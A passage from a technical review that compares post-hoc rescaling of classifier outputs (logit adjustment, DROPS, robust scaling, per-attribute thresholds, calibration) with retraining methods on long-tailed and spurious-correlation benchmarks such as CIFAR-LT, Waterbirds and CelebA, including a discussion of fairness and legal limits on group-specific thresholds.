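| ERM | 91.87 | 82.31 | 77.02 | 64.34 | 47.58 | 43.39 |
| Correction by training counts | 92.61 | 83.82 | 78.29 | 65.85 | 52.93 | 48.68 |
| Correction by average predictions | 92.82 | 84.14 | 79.43 | 65.95 | 53.42 | 49.61 |
| Second training stage | 93.18 | 86.01 | 80.75 | 68.12 | 57.37 | 52.71 |
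| Second stage, then correction | 93.45 | 87.26 | 85.77 | 68.15 | 57.39 | 52.92 |

On imbalanced classes, retraining outperforms rescaling at every ratio. At a ratio of 100, the better post-hoc correction achieves half of the improvement from the second stage of training on CIFAR-10 and 60% of it on CIFAR-100. Applying a correction after that stage adds almost nothing on CIFAR-100, but it adds five points on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 200, so a network trained with the adjusted loss can still favour common classes.

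Post-hoc correction comes closer to matching retraining on larger datasets. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, it raised ERM's accuracy from 48.63% to 53.24%, while the weaker version of the second stage reached 53.23%. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, the correction reached 71.15% and the weaker second stage 70.81%. *Prior2Posterior* also applied the correction to twelve existing networks on these two datasets and improved all of them, by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

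Differences in the starting network can outweigh all of this. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100, ERM reaches 47.58% in *Prior2Posterior* but 37.96% in the experiments of Wei and colleagues. Correcting by the training counts adds a similar amount in each, 5.4 and 5.7 points respectively, and the corrected network of Wei and colleagues is still less accurate than the uncorrected one in *Prior2Posterior*. The gains are less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the same correction added 1.5 points in one paper and 8.7 in the other.

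Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, start from networks trained with Balanced Softmax. They retrain only each network's final classifier, using batches of the original training images with equal numbers from each class. At an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy on the rarest classes rose by 5.15 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.83 on CIFAR-10. The gain was 6.92 points on ImageNet-LT, where overall accuracy fell somewhat, and 9.78 on Places-LT, a similar set of scene photographs. A more elaborate version, which added artificial examples near the boundaries between classes, did about four points worse than plain retraining on the rarest CIFAR-100 classes.

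These improvements do not by themselves show that retraining the classifier is better than rescaling. The second stage combines balanced batches with a loss that already corrects for imbalance. If training reached the optimum of that loss, the network's score for class y would be

log p(x|y) − log π_y

plus a term common to all classes, where π_y is the class's training share. The best score for equal priors is log p(x|y) alone. The second stage therefore pushes predictions past equal priors, towards a mixture in which the rare classes are the common ones. This is the double correction that Menon and colleagues warned against. A scaling factor could favour the rare classes in the same way, so a fair test would compare the retrained classifier with a rescaled version of the same Balanced Softmax network. The push may be useful when the first stage has not removed all of the bias, as the results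 on CIFAR suggest, since overall accuracy there held steady or rose.

The best strength for the correction still has to be found by trial and error. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) notes that it can depend on the dataset and the model, and uses grid search to choose it. This supports fitting the correction to data, as DROPS does, rather than relying on the training counts alone.

Recent training methods also add post-hoc correction. *CLEAR* (2026), which combines several networks, applies it at a tenth of the usual strength. In the paper's table for CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, logit adjustment reaches 50.5% and DRO-LT, which trains for more robust features of rare classes, reaches 47.3%. Most of the difference comes from the rarest classes, where logit adjustment reaches 31.9% and DRO-LT reaches 23.8%. *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) changes how the network arranges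 each class's features during training, then applies logit adjustment to the trained network.

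## Can class-level scaling correct a spurious correlation?

A spurious correlation is harder to correct with one factor per class than a change in class frequencies, because the network's bias towards a class depends on the attribute. A network that relies on the background favours "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" when it is land, but the same class factor applies to both backgrounds. The group counts in the training set roughly indicate how well one factor can work for both.

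### An offset and a gap

Suppose a two-class model recognises the attribute a perfectly and gives calibrated probabilities. Bayes' rule splits its log-odds for an image x into two parts:

log [p(1|x,a) / p(0|x,a)] = log [p(x|1,a) / p(x|0,a)] + log [p(1|a) / p(0|a)]

The first part is the evidence from the rest of the image, such as the shape of the bird. The second part, the log prior odds, depends only on the group counts for that attribute value. The Waterbirds training set has 56 images of waterbirds on land and 3,498 of landbirds on land, so the log prior odds of "waterbird" on land are log(56/3,498) = −4.13. On water they are log(1,057/184) = +1.75. In CelebA, the log prior odds of "blond" are −1.14 for women and −3.88 for men.

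If all groups were equally common, these values would all be zero. A class factor adds the same constant to the log-odds of every image, so it moves a dataset's two values up or down together. It can remove their offset (the midpoint between them) but not their gap (the distance between them).

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Log prior odds | −4.13 on land, +1.75 on water | −3.88 for men, −1.14 for women |
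| Offset | −1.19 | −2.51 |
| Gap | 5.88 | 2.73 |
| Log prior odds without the offset | −2.94 and +2.94 | −1.37 and +1.37 |

Scaling should therefore help more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Blond hair is the rarer class for both sexes in CelebA, so both values are negative and the offset makes up much of the bias. In Waterbirds the values have opposite signs, and the gap makes up most of the bias. The odds that a bird is a waterbird are 359 times as high over water as over land, while the odds of blond hair are 15 times as high for women as for men.

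The ordinary correction for class frequency is not always the best class factor. In Waterbirds, it adds 1.20 to the log-odds, which almost exactly removes the offset. In CelebA, it adds 1.74, which is too little and leaves the log prior odds at −2.13 for men and +0.60 for women. A factor fitted to group accuracies can add more than this.

To turn these values into accuracies, suppose that the evidence comes from a normally distributed feature whose class means lie three standard deviations apart in every group. The accuracy on a group is then

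Φ((4.5 − t) / 3)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is how strongly the remaining log prior odds favour the wrong class. For waterbirds on land, t is 4.13 before scaling and 2.94 after it, so accuracy rises from 55% to 70%. For blond men, t falls from 3.88 to 1.37, and accuracy rises from 58% to 85%. With no prior bias at all, every group would reach 93%. The evidence is equally strong in both datasets here, so the difference comes entirely from the group counts.

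### One factor on Waterbirds and CelebA

With two classes, DROPS has only one number to tune. Wei and colleagues compared it over five runs with other methods that use a ResNet-50. The table gives mean and worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, mean | Waterbirds, worst | CelebA, mean | CelebA, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 88.1 | 70.7 | 81.2 | 44.9 |
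| Just Train Twice | no | 89.6 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 79.7 |
| DROPS | no | 88.6 | 77.1 | 89.1 | 79.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 90.1 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 84.5 |
| Group DRO | yes | 91.7 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 88.2 |

DROPS raises worst-group accuracy by 34.5 points on CelebA but by only 6.5 points on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, it remains 12.7 points below group DRO and almost 15 points below DFR, which reaches 92.0% by refitting the last layer on balanced validation images. The Waterbirds gain is about three times the standard deviation across runs for DROPS (2.2 points) and twice that for unscaled ERM (3.3 points), so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

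Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, independently tested the same kind of correction, which they call robust scaling. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, for CelebA and ResNet-50 for Waterbirds. The next table compares both papers' results with the worked example.

| Accuracy before and after scaling (%) | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst | CelebA, mean |
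|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 55 → 70 | 84 → 85 | 58 → 85 | 85 → 91 |
| Wei and colleagues | 70.7 → 77.1 | 88.1 → 88.6 | 44.9 → 79.4 | 81.2 → 89.1 |
| Seo and Han | 76.3 → 81.6 | 89.4 → 89.8 | 34.5 → 82.8 | 77.7 → 91.2 |

The pattern is the same in all three rows, although the starting accuracies differ. On Waterbirds, the mean hardly changes, because a factor that helps waterbirds on land harms landbirds on water by nearly as much. On CelebA, both measures rise a lot.

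Part of the larger gain on CelebA could reflect ERM's lower starting point there. But scaling also closes a larger share of the gap between ERM and group DRO on CelebA than on Waterbirds. The shares are 80% and 34% in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, and 90% and 45% in those of Seo and Han. Two datasets provide only a limited test of the explanation, and real networks neither recognise the attribute perfectly nor give calibrated probabilities. The calculation predicts the direction of the difference better than its size.

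Scaling lowers average accuracy on CelebA, with groups weighted by their training shares, from 95.3% for ERM to 90.7% for DROPS. On Waterbirds, the drop is only 0.1 points. In the worked example, correcting CelebA's large offset lowers accuracy on non-blond women, who make up 44% of the training images, from 97% to 85%, which may explain the larger drop on CelebA.

Wei and colleagues write that DROPS outperforms *Just Train Twice* on CelebA. This is true of mean accuracy and of δ-worst accuracy at radii from 0.05 to 0.5, but the lead shrinks from 3.5 to 1.1 points over that range. In the worst group, DROPS is 0.3 points behind, well within the noise. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* leads by 9 points in the worst group. *Just Train Twice* retrains the network, so it can reduce the gap.

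The δ-worst figures in this experiment look sound, because no method exceeds their upper limit. With four groups and a radius of 0.5, the adversary can put 73% of the weight on the worst group, which sets that limit. DROPS exceeded a similar limit on CIFAR-10.

### The trade-off curves of Seo and Han

Seo and Han wanted to know how much of the benefit of debiasing methods comes from moving along a trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy that is already available with ordinary training. They tried 401 scaling factors, from about 0.00006 to 17,000, on a trained network and plotted worst-group accuracy against average accuracy for each. The curve shows every combination of the two that a class factor can reach. They then picked the factor that did best on validation images with group labels and applied it to the test images.

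Seo and Han's results for class reweighting support the analysis of offset and gap. This method weights each training example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class, so it is the training counterpart of a class factor. It raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 70.6% on CelebA but left it almost unchanged on Waterbirds (76.1% against 76.3%). They observe that on CelebA the reweighted network lies on the ERM network's curve. Scaling could therefore have reached the same point without retraining.

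They also summarise each curve in one number, robust coverage. For each minimum average accuracy, they find the highest worst-group accuracy that any scaling factor achieves while meeting that minimum. Robust coverage is the area under these values when plotted against the minimum. A method whose curve lies higher has greater coverage, regardless of where its original predictions fall on the curve.

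The next table gives their CelebA results in per cent. LfF trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are relatively hard for the biased network. Group reweighting weights each example by the inverse of its group's frequency.

| Method | Worst group, unscaled | Worst group, scaled | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
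| Class reweighting | 70.6 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| LfF | 55.6 | 78.7 | 74.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.1 | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Group subsampling | 87.8 | 88.3 | 83.6 |
| Group reweighting | 88.6 | 90.0 | 86.9 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 89.7 | 87.3 |

The methods in the second to fourth rows appear to improve greatly on ERM before scaling, but not after. After scaling, *Just Train Twice* ties with ERM in the worst group, but its much lower coverage means it gives up more average accuracy for the same robustness. LfF does worse than ERM on both measures.

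### Does scaled ERM match the debiasing methods?

Seo and Han claim that scaled ERM matches or outperforms recent debiasing methods. For class factors, the CelebA results support this only for methods that do not use group labels in training. Group reweighting and group DRO, which use these labels, have worst-group accuracies nearly 6 points above scaled ERM's even without scaling, and their coverage is about 4 points higher. Scaling also improves them little, as expected if training has already removed most of the offset.

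The claim is even weaker on Waterbirds. With a single factor, ERM reaches 81.6%, while group DRO reaches 88.0% without scaling. Coverage is 76.1% for ERM and 83.4% for group DRO. No point on ERM's curve matches group DRO's combination of accuracies, so group DRO has changed something that class factors can't. Seo and Han do not test *Just Train Twice* or LfF on this dataset, but the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that scaled ERM would perform worse than *Just Train Twice*.

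Results are mixed on the other two datasets, the online comments of CivilComments and the satellite images of FMoW. The classes in FMoW are 62 kinds of building or land use, and the attribute combines the region of the world with the year. The training images were taken before the validation and test images.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CivilComments, unscaled | CivilComments, scaled | FMoW, unscaled | FMoW, scaled |
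|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 35.7 |
| Group reweighting | 64.7 | 66.0 | 31.4 | 35.5 |
| Group DRO | 67.7 | 68.8 | 33.7 | 36.0 |

On CivilComments, as on CelebA, scaling closes most of the gap between ERM and group DRO. On FMoW, ERM already does better than the two robust methods, and scaling adds only 1.2 points, even though it can adjust 62 factors instead of two. FMoW probably has little bias that class factors can remove. Satellite images from other years may also look different, and rescaling cannot correct a change in the images.

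Trying every combination of factors would take too long with many classes, so Seo and Han choose one class's factor at a time and hold the earlier ones fixed. This greedy search seems to work about as well as a full search. On FairFace, a set of face photographs with nine classes, it raised worst-group accuracy from 15.8% to 19.2%, while a full search reached 19.0%. Average accuracy fell from 54.1% to 53.3%.

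The paper's main tables can make scaling appear to raise worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy, because each column uses its own scaling factor. For scaled ERM on CelebA, the tables list 82.8% worst-group accuracy and 95.8% average accuracy, but no single factor gave both. An appendix lists the worst-group and average accuracies obtained with the same factor.

| Scaled ERM on CelebA | Worst group | Average |
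|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 34.5% | 95.5% |
| Factor chosen for the worst group | 82.1% | 92.2% |
| Factor chosen for the average | 45.0% | 95.8% |

The worst-group figure differs slightly between the main table and the appendix. Improving worst-group accuracy lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points, similar to the 4.6 points that DROPS lost. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by a smaller amount, to 81.6%, but average accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

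Seo and Han concede that scaling does not produce features free of the spurious attribute, and suggest that existing training methods may not either. Their results make this plausible for class reweighting, which scaling can imitate. For group DRO on Waterbirds, the curves alone don't show whether training improved the features or only combined them better. *Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness* examined features directly and found that different robust training methods learn practically identical representations, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, ERM's features should be enough for a more flexible correction.

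### Scaling a network with a refitted last layer

Wei and colleagues also applied DROPS after DFR. They write that this combination, DROPS\*, outperforms all the other methods in most settings, most clearly on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the differences are too small to show an improvement.

| Accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | DFR | DFR, then DROPS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.29 | 93.42 |
| 0.05-worst | 92.98 | 93.08 |
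| 0.2-worst | 92.70 | 92.76 |
| 0.5-worst | 92.42 | 92.45 |
| Worst group | 92.01 | 91.99 |

The largest difference is 0.13 points, while the standard deviations across runs range from 0.6 to 1.6 points. We would expect small differences, because DFR removes both the offset and the gap by fitting the last layer to equally sized groups, in which the log prior odds are zero for both backgrounds. Its groups are also close in accuracy, with the worst only 1.3 points below the mean, so using a class factor to trade accuracy between the classes can gain almost nothing.

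Adding a class factor to DFR would make more sense if the last layer had been fitted for one set of priors and the user then wanted another. Refitting the factor takes seconds and leaves the features and last layer unchanged.

### One factor for each class and attribute value

The gap disappears if the scaling factor may depend on the attribute. Wei and colleagues prove a version of their main theorem for this case. If the classifier knows the attribute a as well as the image x, the scorer with the lowest worst-case loss within the radius has the form

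f_y(x,a) ∝ [g\*(a,y) / p(y|a)] · p(y|x,a)

where g\* is the least favourable set of group priors within the radius and p(y|a) is the share of class y among training examples with attribute a. The proof is the same as for classes, except that the classifier now chooses its prediction separately for every pair of image and attribute. With two classes and two attribute values, there are four factors, but only the ratio of the two factors within each attribute value affects the decision. Two numbers are therefore enough.

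If the target has equal group frequencies and the radius is zero, the factor is proportional to 1/p(y|a). In Waterbirds, this adds 4.13 to the log-odds of "waterbird" on land and subtracts 1.75 on water, which sets both log prior odds to zero. This is equivalent to predicting "waterbird" when its original predicted probability exceeds 1.6% on land or 85% on water. A single threshold of 23% for both backgrounds would remove only the offset.

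Suppose the model gives a bird photographed on land a 10% probability of being a waterbird. The prior probability of a waterbird on land was only 1.6%, so the bird itself looks like a waterbird. The model classifies it as one using the threshold for land, but not using the common threshold. A bird on water with a 50% probability looks like a landbird, because the prior on water was 85%. The model wrongly classifies it as a waterbird using the common threshold, but not using the threshold for water.

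The earlier example has a bird feature b, a background feature G and log-odds of 2b + 2.94 · G. The two corrections cancel the background term exactly, so accuracy becomes 84% in every group, the same as after refitting the last layer. The results match only if the background has the same effect on every image's score. If the network also gives the bird feature less weight when the background is water, refitting may correct this, but a constant for each background cannot.

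Wei and colleagues give the theorem but test only the version with one class factor. They suggest using attribute-specific factors if the attribute is readily available when the classifier is used, such as when data come from different devices or sensors.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) had already used separate thresholds in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, where they asked whether networks with far more parameters than training examples are bound to do badly on rare groups. They found that the groups formed reasonably distinct clusters in the features of such networks, and that the groups' scores were consistently shifted relative to one another. A separate threshold for each attribute value can undo such a shift, and they chose these thresholds on a validation set. As an alternative, they retrained the final classifier on the same features, for example after discarding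 part of the larger groups.

Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training. Menon and colleagues also report that, once corrected, larger networks can do better on the worst group, so network size was not itself the problem. In the abstract, they limit their conclusion to "certain settings". The calculation from group counts predicts the consistent shift they observed, but a network can only show this shift if its features separate the classes within each attribute value.

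A correction for groups can also go into the training loss. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) uses a loss that encourages wide margins for minority groups and combines it with a method for mixing training examples. It reports state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks without group labels for the training images. Unlike a threshold, such a correction requires a new training run whenever the target changes.

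### Guessing the attribute or using clusters

Photographs rarely come with a label for their background, so Seo and Han train a separate classifier to predict the attribute and apply the scaling factors for the value it predicts. This method, called attribute-specific robust scaling, raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.4% and 88.0% for group DRO.

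The attribute classifier needs few labels, because a spurious attribute is usually easy to recognise. The table shows how the CelebA results depend on the share of training images with attribute labels.

| Share with attribute labels | Accuracy of the attribute classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| 1% | 95.8% | 88.5% |
| 0.1% | 92.6% | 88.4% |

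The last row corresponds to about 160 labelled images. The result may be less reassuring for datasets with a larger gap, because a wrong guess then does more harm. In the worked example with three standard deviations between the classes, mistaking a blond man for a woman lowers the chance of a correct decision from 93% to 72%, while mistaking a land background for water lowers it from 93% to 32% for a waterbird. If the attribute classifier were wrong on 7.4% of every group, the expected drop in accuracy would be 1.6 points on CelebA and 4.5 on Waterbirds.

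A second method, which Seo and Han call instance-wise robust scaling, needs no attribute labels for the classifier. It divides the validation images into 20 clusters by their features and fits separate class factors for each cluster. Each new image then gets the factors of the cluster with the nearest centre. The method still needs group labels on the validation images, because it chooses the factors by group accuracy.

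| ERM, factors chosen for the worst group | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 76.3% | 97.2% | 34.5% | 95.5% |
| One factor per class | 81.6% | 97.2% | 82.1% | 92.2% |
| Factors for each cluster | 89.3% | 94.1% | 87.2% | 91.5% |

Using 20 sets of factors instead of one raised accuracy by 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 5.1 on CelebA. The gain was larger on Waterbirds, which has the larger gap, and this suggests that the clusters partly separate the attribute values. Accuracy on Waterbirds rose gradually with the number of clusters and levelled off above about ten. So the ERM features that seemed inadequate with one set of factors are good enough to match group DRO's 88.0%.

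For ERM, the scaling factors that gave 89.3% robust accuracy on Waterbirds lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points, and those that gave 87.2% on CelebA lowered it by 4 points. Seo and Han say that this method can improve robust and average accuracy together, which is true for some networks that had already been trained for robustness. On CelebA, scaling by cluster raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 88.4% to 90.0% and its average accuracy from 93.2% to 93.5%, though gains of this size are within the variation between runs.

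Clusters add less on the other two datasets, raising ERM's worst-group accuracy by a further 1.5 points on CivilComments, to 67.0%, and by 0.5 points on FMoW, to 36.2%. Seo and Han write that ERM with clusters beats group DRO on CivilComments in average accuracy and is competitive in the worst group. But the two accuracies again come from factors chosen separately, so the comparison does not show that one classifier achieves both.

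These corrections have different requirements. The counts below are for two classes and two attribute values.

| Correction | Numbers to fit | Labels needed for fitting | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per class | 1 | groups, on validation images | the image |
| Factors by known attribute | 2 | groups, on validation images | the image and its true attribute |
| Factors by estimated attribute | 2, plus an attribute classifier | the same, plus some attribute labels for training | the image |
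| Factors by cluster | 20 | groups, on validation images | the image and its features |

All four versions leave the original network unchanged. The cluster version needs the network's features, which a company that offers only predictions may not provide. The other versions can work with predicted probabilities alone, although an attribute classifier needs the images. A user with a joint model of class and attribute can sum over the possible attribute values, as Sun and colleagues do, instead of guessing a single value.

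### Treating people differently by attribute

Separate thresholds are uncontroversial when the attribute is a photo's background or the type of sensor, but harder to defend when it is sex or race. For CelebA, equal group priors lead to thresholds of 2% for men and 24% for women. A man with a 10% predicted probability of being blond is then labeled blond, while a woman with a 20% probability is not.

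The usual defence of separate thresholds is that the scores already depend on sex. The model gives the man a low probability partly because few men in the training data are blond. His photograph contains evidence for blond hair, since it raises his probability from 2% to 10%. The woman's photograph contains slight evidence against it. Separate thresholds remove the effect of sex from the decision, so people with the same evidence get the same label.

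Separate thresholds for men and women can also equalise error rates. A common fairness criterion, equalised odds, requires that men and women in the same true class have the same chance of a correct decision. In the worked example, a single class factor gives 97% accuracy for blond women and 85% for blond men, but 85% for non-blond women and 97% for non-blond men. Separate thresholds give 93% in all four groups. If the evidence were weaker for one sex, equalising error rates would generally require making decisions for the other sex less accurate than they could be.

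Equal error rates can also make predicted labels much less reliable for one sex than the other, and worst-group accuracy does not show this. If the accuracy is 93% in every CelebA group and the groups have their training sizes, only 22% of the men whom the classifier labels blond are blond, compared with 82% of the women. Blond men are so rare that even a small error rate among other men produces more false blond labels than correct ones. This matters little for hair colour, but it would matter for a medical test, where most of the men with a positive result would undergo unnecessary further examination, or for a system that flags people as likely fraudsters.

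The law can forbid separate thresholds even where they would make error rates more equal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using an attribute classifier to infer a person's sex and then choosing the threshold accordingly may not avoid such a rule. Clusters aren't labelled by sex, but separate thresholds for them may have nearly the same effect if one cluster contains mostly men and another mostly women.

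Where decisions must not depend on the attribute, a single class factor, group DRO and DFR can still be used. They use group labels only to fit or choose the model, then apply one rule to everyone. For data like Waterbirds, where most of the bias is gap, DFR reaches high worst-group accuracy with less compute than group DRO because it refits only the last layer.

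## When the fitted factors hold on new data

Most of the experiments so far fitted the factors on validation images that closely resembled the test images. In practice, a correction can fail because the validation set has few examples of the rarest group, the network learned a different prior from the one in the label counts, or the new images come from another camera or hospital.

### How many examples of the rarest group?

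If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is a, its measured accuracy on n independent examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). The third and fourth rows below use the smallest validation groups in Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Examples of the group | Standard error at 80% accuracy | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
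| 133 (waterbirds on land) | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |
| 182 (blond men) | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |

The formula assumes that examples are independent, but medical images often aren't. CheXpert has 3.4 X-rays per patient on average. If a classifier were either right on all of a patient's images or wrong on all of them, 100 images would give as much information about its accuracy as 29 independent images. The standard error at 80% accuracy would then be 7.4 percentage points instead of 4.0.

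Seo and Han measured how the size of the validation set affects scaling on CelebA. They fitted one factor per class and, separately, a set of factors for each of 20 clusters, using between 1% and 100% of the validation images. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation across three runs in brackets. The values in the second column hold if the sample is random.

| Share of validation set | Expected number of blond men | One factor per class | Factors for each cluster |
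|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 182 | 82.8% (3.3) | 88.7% (0.9) |
| 50% | 91 | 83.3% (3.7) | 86.9% (2.0) |
| 10% | 18 | 82.4% (4.3) | 84.4% (6.3) |
| 1% | 2 | 79.2% (10.3) | 60.4% (14.4) |

One factor per class works surprisingly well even when the validation sample contains only two blond men, probably because the other groups also constrain the factor. In the earlier worked example for CelebA, the best class factor raised accuracy on blond men from 58% to 85%. If the validation sample contained no blond men, the best factor would be the one that balances blond and non-blond women, which would raise accuracy on blond men to 72%. A random 1% sample has about a one in six chance of containing no blond men, which helps explain the large standard deviation.

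With 1% of the validation set, the cluster version has about ten images per cluster, and most clusters contain no blond men. At 10%, its lead over one factor per class is 2 points, well within the variation between runs. The extra flexibility therefore helps only when the validation set is fairly large. Three runs give at best a rough idea of this variation, and some of it comes from differences between the trained networks, since unscaled ERM has a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The 88.7% for the full set is 1.5 points higher than the figure in the paper's main results.

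Seo and Han also plotted accuracy against the scaling factor for the validation and test images, and the two curves nearly coincide. This shows that the best factor transfers between two samples from the same collection of photographs, but not whether it transfers to photographs from elsewhere.

Sampling noise affects DROPS in another way, because its weights grow exponentially with the measured error rates. Wei and colleagues had about 50 validation images for each CIFAR-100 class. For a class with a true error rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 7 points. At λ = 0.2, measuring an error rate 7 points too high multiplies the class's weight by exp(0.07/0.2), or 1.4. At λ = 0.5, the same overestimate multiplies the weight by only 1.15. A smaller radius raises λ, so it also limits the effect of noise.

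With many classes, some will look bad by chance. If all 100 classes had a true accuracy of 40%, the lowest of 100 accuracies measured on 50 images each would be around 23%. The adversary would put extra weight on that class even though it is no harder than the others. Worst-class accuracy on a test set has the same bias, so the worst-class figures for CIFAR-100 probably understate how well the models do on their hardest class.

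### Calibrating with a temperature and class constants

A larger validation set does not repair probabilities that are wrong, as the model-error term in the convergence bound for DROPS already indicates. The calibration that Sun and colleagues use, with a temperature T and a constant b_m for each group, replaces the log-score l_m(x) of group m with

l_m(x)/T + b_m

and converts the results back to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the network less confident. Sun and colleagues fit T and the constants on labelled validation data from the training distribution.

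Fitting the constants by minimising the logarithmic loss makes the average predicted probability of each group equal to that group's share of the calibration data. This follows from setting the derivative of the loss with respect to b_m to zero.

If the groups in the calibration set are equal in size, the fitted constants already move the predictions towards equal priors, so dividing by the training prior afterwards would correct for the imbalance twice. A user with a balanced calibration set can avoid this by weighting its examples to match the group shares in the training data before fitting the constants.

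Whether a user needs this step depends on how the factors are chosen. A free search over class factors, like Seo and Han's, can reach the same decisions without either part of the calibration. Adding b_m is the same as multiplying by a factor, so the search can include it in the class factors. If over-confidence doubles every log-score, doubling the logarithms of the best factors gives the same decisions as before.

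DROPS has less freedom, because it computes its factors from the training prior and a set of weights within the radius. The earlier network was trained on classes in a 90:10 ratio, and over-confidence stretched its log-scores 3.5 times. For equal priors, its rare class needs a factor about 2,000 times that of the common class, when 9 times would be enough without the over-confidence. A radius of 0.1 allows a ratio of at most 23. Reaching 2,000 would take a radius of 0.67, which lets the adversary put almost all the weight on the rare class. Part of the radius that a user chooses to protect against changing priors may therefore be correcting for over-confidence.

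When Sun and colleagues left calibration out of their chest X-ray experiment, all the methods had a lower AUC and varied more between runs, though their order stayed the same. Calibration can affect AUC here because the model adds two of its four joint probabilities to get the probability of disease, so changing the four can change how the X-rays are ranked. Recalibrating a two-class model would preserve the ranking and leave its AUC unchanged. In another test, adapting to the new priors still helped uncalibrated gradient-boosted trees on Colored MNIST, so poor calibration does not always cancel the benefit.

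Class constants made EM estimation much more accurate in tests by Alexandari and colleagues, but made it less accurate on ImageNet in tests by Sipka and colleagues. The number of examples per class may explain the difference. The constant for a class with k calibration examples has a standard error of at least about 1/√k. With five examples that is 0.45, enough to make the corresponding factor wrong by more than half. The constants can be estimated well with ten classes and thousands of images, but fitting only a temperature may be safer when there are a thousand classes, many of them rare.

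### The prior that the network has learned

Most users take the training prior from the label counts, while *Prior2Posterior* uses the network's average predictions, which it calls the effective prior. On CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 200, the network favoured the common classes more strongly than the counts implied, so a correction based on the counts was too small for those classes.

Suppose two classes have training shares of 90% and 10%. On held-out images of the rare class, the network gives that class an average probability of 0.40, and on images of the common class it gives the rare class 0.02. The effective prior of the rare class is

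0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058

For equal target priors, the threshold for predicting the rare class is then 5.8% instead of 10%, so the prediction for an image with a rare-class probability of 8% changes from the common class to the rare one.

*Prior2Posterior* mostly computes the average over the training images, which can hide the problem. A network that has memorised its training set gives every training image a probability near one for the correct label. The average then nearly matches each class's share of the training set, even if the network strongly favours common classes on new images. Using held-out images avoids this. A balanced held-out set also works if the user weights each class by its training share, as in the example.

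The effective prior worked modestly better than label counts on the imbalanced CIFAR datasets. Some of that gain may not come from the better prior, because the method also tunes the strength of the correction on held-out images. On ImageNet-LT, the correction raised ERM's accuracy on rare classes from 14.9% to 36.0% and lowered it on common classes from 68.1% to 63.4%.

The choice of prior matters more for a network whose training already corrected for imbalance. On ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist, networks trained with a logit-adjusted loss had higher effective priors for rare classes than the priors implied by the class counts. On ImageNet-LT, correcting by the counts lowered accuracy, while correcting by the effective prior raised it. For these networks, *Prior2Posterior* combines an estimate from the training images with one from balanced held-out images. This improved accuracy by 0.3 to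 0.9 points over no correction and did better than either estimate alone.

In the theory behind the method, a correction is optimal if the average corrected prediction on test data equals the test prior. This standard is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests, because a model that gives every image the test prior meets it without being able to tell any classes apart. Comparing the average prediction with the test prior is therefore a useful check for leftover bias, but a match does not show that individual predictions are right.

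### Pretrained models without class counts

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from images and their captions, and it classifies a new image by comparing it with a written description of each class. A language model can classify a review by choosing between the words "positive" and "negative". Both models can favour some answers over others, but neither was trained on a list of classes with known frequencies, so there are no class counts to divide their predictions by.

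*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimates this bias in language models by giving them an input with no content, such as "N/A", and dividing later predictions by the resulting probabilities, which is the same as applying ordinary class factors. Suppose a model gives "N/A" a 70% probability of being positive and a real review 60%. Dividing yields 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative, so the prediction for the review changes to negative. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 30 points. The bias depends on the prompt's wording and examples, so a user has to estimate the factors again after changing either.

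For vision-language models, *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the class bias from the new task's data, without access to the pretraining data, and subtracts it from the log-scores before combining the original model with a fine-tuned one. The effective prior could serve the same purpose, since it needs only predictions and some labelled images, though *Prior2Posterior* tests it on conventional image classifiers.

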